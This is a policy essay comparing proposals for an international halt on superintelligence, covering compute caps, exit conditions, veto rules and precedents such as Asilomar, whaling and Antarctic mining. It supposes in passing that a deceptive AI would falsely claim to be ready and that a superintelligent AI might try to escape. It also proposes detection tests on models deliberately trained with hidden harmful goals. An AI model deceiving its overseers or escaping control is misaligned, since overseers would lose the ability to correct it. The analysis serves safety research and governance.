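Aguirre's plan depends most on the cap. It does not restrict research in general, and its way of counting computation leaves out many experiments. According to the *Appendixes* (2025) to his essay, if a company trains several models and people decide to discard some of them, the computation used to train those does not count towards the total for the model it keeps. A company could therefore spend years looking for better methods without using up any of its allowance. The agency would have to keep lowering the limit, and the licences would have to control any dangerous systems that became possible beneath it.

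The MAGIC treaty has the same weakness with a lower limit, since researchers outside the joint laboratory could still look for more efficient methods.

MIRI relies mainly on stopping research and uses the cap as a margin of safety while the ban takes effect. This is the most consistent answer to the problem of duration, but the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last for decades if necessary. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough.

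ControlAI's plan is somewhere in between. Its ban on AIs that improve AIs might bring progress back to the threefold rate that people achieved with very little help from AI. That rate is still far too fast for a fixed licensing threshold to last 20 years. ControlAI would need to lower its thresholds repeatedly, restrict human research too, or rely on regulators to recognise dangerous abilities directly.

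Plan A does not need a fixed cap, because it limits capability instead. Governments would also steer companies towards improving models with more computation rather than better algorithms, since a secret project could copy new algorithms much more easily. The AI Futures Project expects its publication rule to weaken the incentive to discover new algorithms.

A critic replied that AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their discoveries away, as Google did with the transformer, and that governments should restrict the spread of new methods. Publication probably does help other researchers build on a discovery, but it also weakens the incentive to make one. It is unclear which effect is larger, and Plan A's timetable partly depends on the answer.

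### Measuring the rate

Before any halt, an AI company could test how much a cap on computation would slow research. It could give two similar research teams a year to reduce the computation needed to train a small model, with one team allowed a tenth of the other's computing capacity, and then test both teams' methods in a larger model. If the team with less capacity did nearly as well, limiting computation would do little to slow research. If its methods worked only in small models, a cap would look much more durable.

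Once a halt began, MIRI's technical body could measure progress directly, because it would already have the power to test approved models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. But those models could use only approved techniques, so they might improve slowly while researchers elsewhere discovered much better techniques.

A small supervised team could avoid this problem. Each year, it would try to reach the same set of abilities with as little computation as possible, using every method known to the inspectors. These would include accidental discoveries, which Scher and colleagues want researchers to report through secure channels. The team would have to keep its results secret, and it would still miss unreported methods.

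After two years, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of nine if the threefold annual rate had continued, but by a factor of only 1.9 if progress had been slow enough for the halt to last 20 years. Even imperfect tests should show the difference. If the result was close to nine, governments would have to restrict research more tightly or prepare for the halt to end much sooner.

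## How a halt would end and who could then build

A halt might end because better algorithms made its limits ineffective or because a country withdrew. Under the roadmaps, it should instead end deliberately, once someone has shown that further development is safe. That requires an exit condition, a way to tell whether researchers have met it, and someone with the authority to decide.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a petition the Future of Life Institute published in October, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Miotti wrote in Persuasion that supporters of a prohibition that autumn included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement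 does not specify who should judge whether its two conditions have been met, and such a group would probably find that harder to agree on than the conditions themselves.

| Plan | Exit condition | Who decides | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | A mature science of intelligence | Unclear | Not specified |
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored project | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Consensus |
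| Aguirre | Safety, for example with provable guarantees | An international agency and its members | Not specified |
| Plan A | Enough safety at each step, then AIs that people can trust | The American and Chinese governments | Both must agree |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | None, because the ban is permanent | Congress could repeal it | Ordinary legislation |

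### Whether anyone could tell

Aguirre's example is the easiest to check and probably the hardest to meet. In the *Appendixes* to his essay, he would let the agency raise the compute cap if it judged this safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". A computer can check a mathematical proof that a program always obeys a stated rule, so China and the United States would not have to trust each other's proofs. But programmers have managed such proofs mainly for small programs that people wrote by hand. One of the best known covers seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and took about 20 person-years.

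Proving that a leading AI model follows a rule would be hard, because the model has billions or trillions of weights and somebody would first have to write the rule in mathematical terms. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people, so even a flawless proof could be based on the wrong rule. Aguirre offers provable guarantees only as an example, so the agency could accept less.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the simplest solution would be to find out how much intelligence is too much and stop well short of it, the way engineers leave a margin of safety. Nobody can determine that limit yet, so until there is a science of intelligence, he would test AIs on the same tasks as remote workers and treat any system that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold.

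Researchers could check whether such a science existed by predicting a model's abilities before training it and letting others score the predictions. But all the successful predictions would be about systems below the line. Engineers know how steel beams fail because they have broken many of them, and nobody could safely do the same with superintelligences.

MIRI's conditions raise a similar problem, since they may include an alignment field that has solved such problems for years. If a method has worked in N independent trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. So 300 successes would show that the method fails less than about 1% of the time, and 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%. Even then, the result would apply only to systems like those in the trials. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear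 only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers could not safely build a track record that covers those problems, so they would also need a theory of why the method should keep working.

Plan A replaces one large judgement with many small ones, with the advantage that each rise in the ceiling gives researchers some evidence about the next. The last step is different because people would hand AIs much of the work of making later AIs safe. Two of the plan's authors, writing about a less favourable scenario, would hand over this work once the first AIs were aligned, wise and competent enough to improve their successors in all three respects. If people misjudged the first AIs, the error could grow with each generation. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs asked for more time, but a deceptive AI would claim to be ready.

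Pollsters could measure scientific consensus, which might mean that nine in ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe below 1%. The field was far from that in 2023, when 38% of respondents to the survey that MIRI cites put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The result would also depend on whom the pollsters asked. People who work for AI companies know the systems best but would profit from ending the halt. After a 20-year halt, many of those who most wanted to build superintelligence would have left for other work, so the remaining researchers might be unusually hard to convince that the risk was low.

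Public support has the same problem on a larger scale. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure doesn't measure whether they would accept superintelligence after scientists had declared it safe. Americans also can't consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, who would face the same danger. And the Chinese government could report whatever level of support it liked.

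The Sanders–Casar bill avoids these questions by having no exit condition. But a later Congress could repeal the ban through ordinary legislation without any finding about safety, so the permanent ban might be easier to lift than MIRI's conditional one. Miotti's article in Persuasion also calls for a prohibition without an exit condition. He argues that no technical solution is in sight, and that even if a scientist found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead. This suggests that to justify lifting a halt, governments would need both a safe method and a way to make sure that everyone used it.

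### Vetoes and unofficial exits

MIRI's draft has the clearest voting rule. Its Executive Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues think this would protect the halt from short-term pressure to relax the limits.

A fixed threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve. A government that wanted a looser halt could therefore get one without winning a vote, by vetoing every proposal to lower the thresholds, unless the treaty cut them automatically each year.

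Scher and colleagues also describe how leaders might end the halt without meeting any of the conditions. If leaders feared that a secret project would soon succeed, they might decide that building superintelligence themselves was less dangerous. Suppose superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 50% of the time if a secret project built it and 20% of the time if a careful official project did, and that the official project could get there first. Leaders who cared only about avoiding catastrophe should then end the halt once they thought the secret project had more than a 40% chance of success.

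That estimate would come from intelligence agencies, and outsiders would find it hard to check. In the late 1950s, American politicians and officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range missiles, and the United States built more missiles in response. A similar mistake about hidden data centres could end a halt even if every country was complying. The treaty could require the Council to share the evidence with independent experts before acting on it, though a government confident in its own intelligence might act before they finished their review.

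### Safety research without stronger models

All the conditions that depend on evidence assume that researchers can make progress on safety during the halt. Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that models were too weak to be worth studying. He says this is less true of today's models, so it is a weaker argument against a new pause, as long as researchers are allowed to keep the models they have.

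Miotti's 2023 treaty would have taken the leading models away, but MIRI's draft and Aguirre's cap would not. Miotti quotes Amodei as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside AI models, so researchers could spend years studying the rest without training anything larger.

Experiments that change a model would be harder. MIRI's limit on further training is 10²³ FLOP, or 0.02% of the estimated computation used to train Grok 4. That would be enough for many small studies, but perhaps not for a method that must change how a large model pursues its goals. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on the approved list, so the technical body would have to approve a new alignment method before such a run could use it.

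Some of those methods would also make AI more capable. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as alignment research, and it later made chatbots useful enough to sell. An official classifying it in advance might reasonably have called it either alignment or capabilities research. MIRI's technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations, though the objection to exempting any laboratory would apply here too.

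The larger disagreement is about whether AI should do the research. Plan A proposes pausing once AIs can do most of it, because stronger AIs would give researchers more help and more closely resemble the dangerous systems. The plan wouldn't go much further by default, since people would have to slow the AIs down to check their work.

Scher and colleagues call a plan to automate alignment research an "irresponsible gamble". The first AIs able to help may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need to make these AIs trustworthy or get useful work out of untrustworthy ones. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely at first sight, and doubt that anyone could justifiably be confident of having done either.

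They make a good case for not relying on automation, but they then need human researchers to solve a problem that may appear fully only in systems the halt forbids. A long halt would help if the obstacle is mainly a lack of understanding, but much less if it is a lack of examples. Two of Plan A's authors mention another route, in which scientists copy human brains into computers so that human-like minds can work at the speed of AIs. They guess very roughly that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, and it would need powerful AIs to help.

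### The power of whoever may build

Even if researchers solved all this, whoever built first would have a technology that did what they wanted. Miotti accepts that solving control would not solve misuse. A more powerful AlphaFold might help someone design a new pathogen even if it never acted on its own initiative. GUARD, ControlAI's proposed joint laboratory, might therefore release some results only to member governments. This would keep the results from terrorists, but it would also give governments tools that their citizens could neither use nor inspect. Solving control would make such tools more useful to a tyrant, because they would be less likely to refuse orders.

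MIRI's draft offers little protection at this stage. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project might develop AI after the halt, but they don't specify who would run it. The American and Chinese members of the Council could agree to lift the restrictions for a project they controlled together, and the other countries would have no vote. Leaving the decision to two governments isn't safe, even though an uncontrolled race might leave even fewer people in charge.

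AI 2040's *Plan A* has a different safeguard: public research and dozens of companies at the frontier, so that no single laboratory would be worth capturing. This addresses the risk that a tiny group, or even one person, could command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. But with more companies, there are more places where something could go wrong, and the two governments would still control the ceiling.

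The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is meant to provide the safety of having a single developer without giving that developer unchecked power. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would hold most of the world's advanced computing capacity at a few remote sites. It would develop AI there, supply it to member states for approved uses, and monitor those uses. The organization could use its own most advanced AIs only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences. States would appoint its leaders for fixed terms.

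The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours created in the early 1950s. Its executive, the High Authority, could act quickly, but ministers from the member states could constrain it on important decisions and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it.

The strategy would let the organisation and the states act against each other. If a state misused AI, the organisation could restrict its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing capacity, with harsher penalties requiring more votes. If the organisation became dangerous, a minority of states (the suggested share is about 30%, though it could be higher) could turn off its computers remotely. As a last resort, a powerful state could bomb the computing sites, which would be far from cities.

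In an organisation of 100 countries, 30 could stop development that the other 70 wanted. This bias is sensible if continuing by mistake could be fatal and stopping by mistake would only be expensive. But it would also let 30 countries demand money or favours in return for leaving the computers on. The remote switches would have to work even if the host country tried to disconnect them. Small states could not carry out the threat of bombing.

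The Coal and Steel Community is also an imperfect model. Its High Authority regulated mines and steelworks and never had the means to defeat its members' armies. An organisation with the world's best AIs might be able to defeat them, and its overseers could struggle to tell whether it was using the AIs only for permitted purposes. The strategy looks more convincing against a slow accumulation of power, which members would have time to notice, than against a sudden seizure.

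### How four earlier halts turned out

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Scher and colleagues note that the resulting guidelines still prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the researchers it funded, and it relaxed them from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen.

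The pause in genetic engineering experiments is the most encouraging precedent, because the scientists found a way to make the experiments safer and then learned from doing them. They used weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Plan A's slow steps and isolated data centres follow the same logic. But a superintelligent AI might try to escape, which bacteria don't do. Biologists who underestimated a risk could also usually expect to tighten the rules after the first accident, and AI developers might not get that chance. The pause also ended before genetic engineering had become an industry, so the scientists had much less to gain from declaring the danger over than AI companies would.

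The American pause on gain-of-function research ended without anyone showing that the work was safe. In October 2014, the government stopped new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy for such research, a condition it could meet however dangerous the research remained. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after creating a system to review proposals. The dispute over the research continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause.

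The Sanders–Casar bill's temporary pause on large models would end in the same kind of way, once a new department had its staff and rules. Such a condition is easy to verify, but meeting it mainly shows that officials have done their work. The gain-of-function pause also depended on the government's control of research grants. AI companies can pay for their own research, so governments would need to restrict them by law.

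Commercial whaling is almost the opposite case. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season, and to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists then developed a method for setting catch limits that would not endanger whale populations, which the commission accepted in 1994. But the ban stayed in place, because lifting it required a three-quarters majority and many members had come to oppose whaling altogether. In 2018, a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again lost by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the commission the next year.

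Something similar could happen under the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Scientists might agree that developers could proceed safely while the public still said no, perhaps because people didn't want machines to replace them. Supporters of the statement would consider this a success, since they ask for both scientific agreement and public support. Governments that had joined a halt believing it was temporary would find it harder to accept, and some might leave as Japan did.

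The whaling ban has survived such losses. Norway never accepted it and resumed commercial hunting in 1993, and Japan killed thousands of whales under an exemption for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's main Antarctic programme didn't qualify for it. Whale populations can recover while a few countries hunt, but according to the roadmaps, a single superintelligence could be enough to kill everyone. An exemption for AI safety research would need much closer supervision than Japan's whaling programme had.

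The ban on Antarctic mining has held best. In 1988, governments negotiated a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls, but Australia and France turned against it. In 1991, the members of the Antarctic Treaty system signed the Madrid Protocol instead, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998. Until 2048, the treaty's voting members can change the ban only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them can call a review conference, but the ban can't end unless a binding system for regulating mining is in force.

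The Antarctic mining ban has lasted partly because it costs so little. Mining under the ice would be extremely expensive, and no country had to close a profitable industry. A halt on superintelligence would require the richest companies in the world to give up their main ambition. Still, AI negotiators could copy the ban's rule about replacement, so that the halt couldn't end until a system for controlling further development was already working. No government could then lift the halt in a hurry and promise to build the institutions later.

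### Tests to run before a halt

There is disagreement about whether safety methods developed on one set of models would work on much stronger ones. Researchers could narrow it now by applying methods from 2023 for detecting deception or correcting bad behaviour, unchanged, to the models of 2026. If most of the methods still worked after such a large jump in ability, research on a fixed set of models would look like a promising use of a halt. If most of them failed, MIRI's hope of solving alignment before building anything stronger would look weaker, and so would the case for lifting a halt based on old results.

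A second experiment could test the claim that people can recognise a trustworthy AI. One team would secretly train harmful goals into some models and leave others alone, and a second team would try to tell them apart. If the second team missed none in 300 attempts, its failure rate would probably be below 1% for flaws of that kind. Governments should raise the difficulty each year, because a real AI might hide its goals better than the first team could.

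Consensus and public support need definitions before anyone can measure them. Governments could choose the experts, the question and the required majority before the halt began, when nobody yet knew which country or company would gain from ending it. They could also hold an early vote on a small relaxation, such as a higher limit for medical AI, to test the procedure.

The safeguards against tyranny need to be tested physically. A group of states could try to switch off a large data centre remotely while its host government tried everything to keep the machines running. If the host succeeded, the group would find out, while the centre still contained only ordinary AI, that the switch didn't work.
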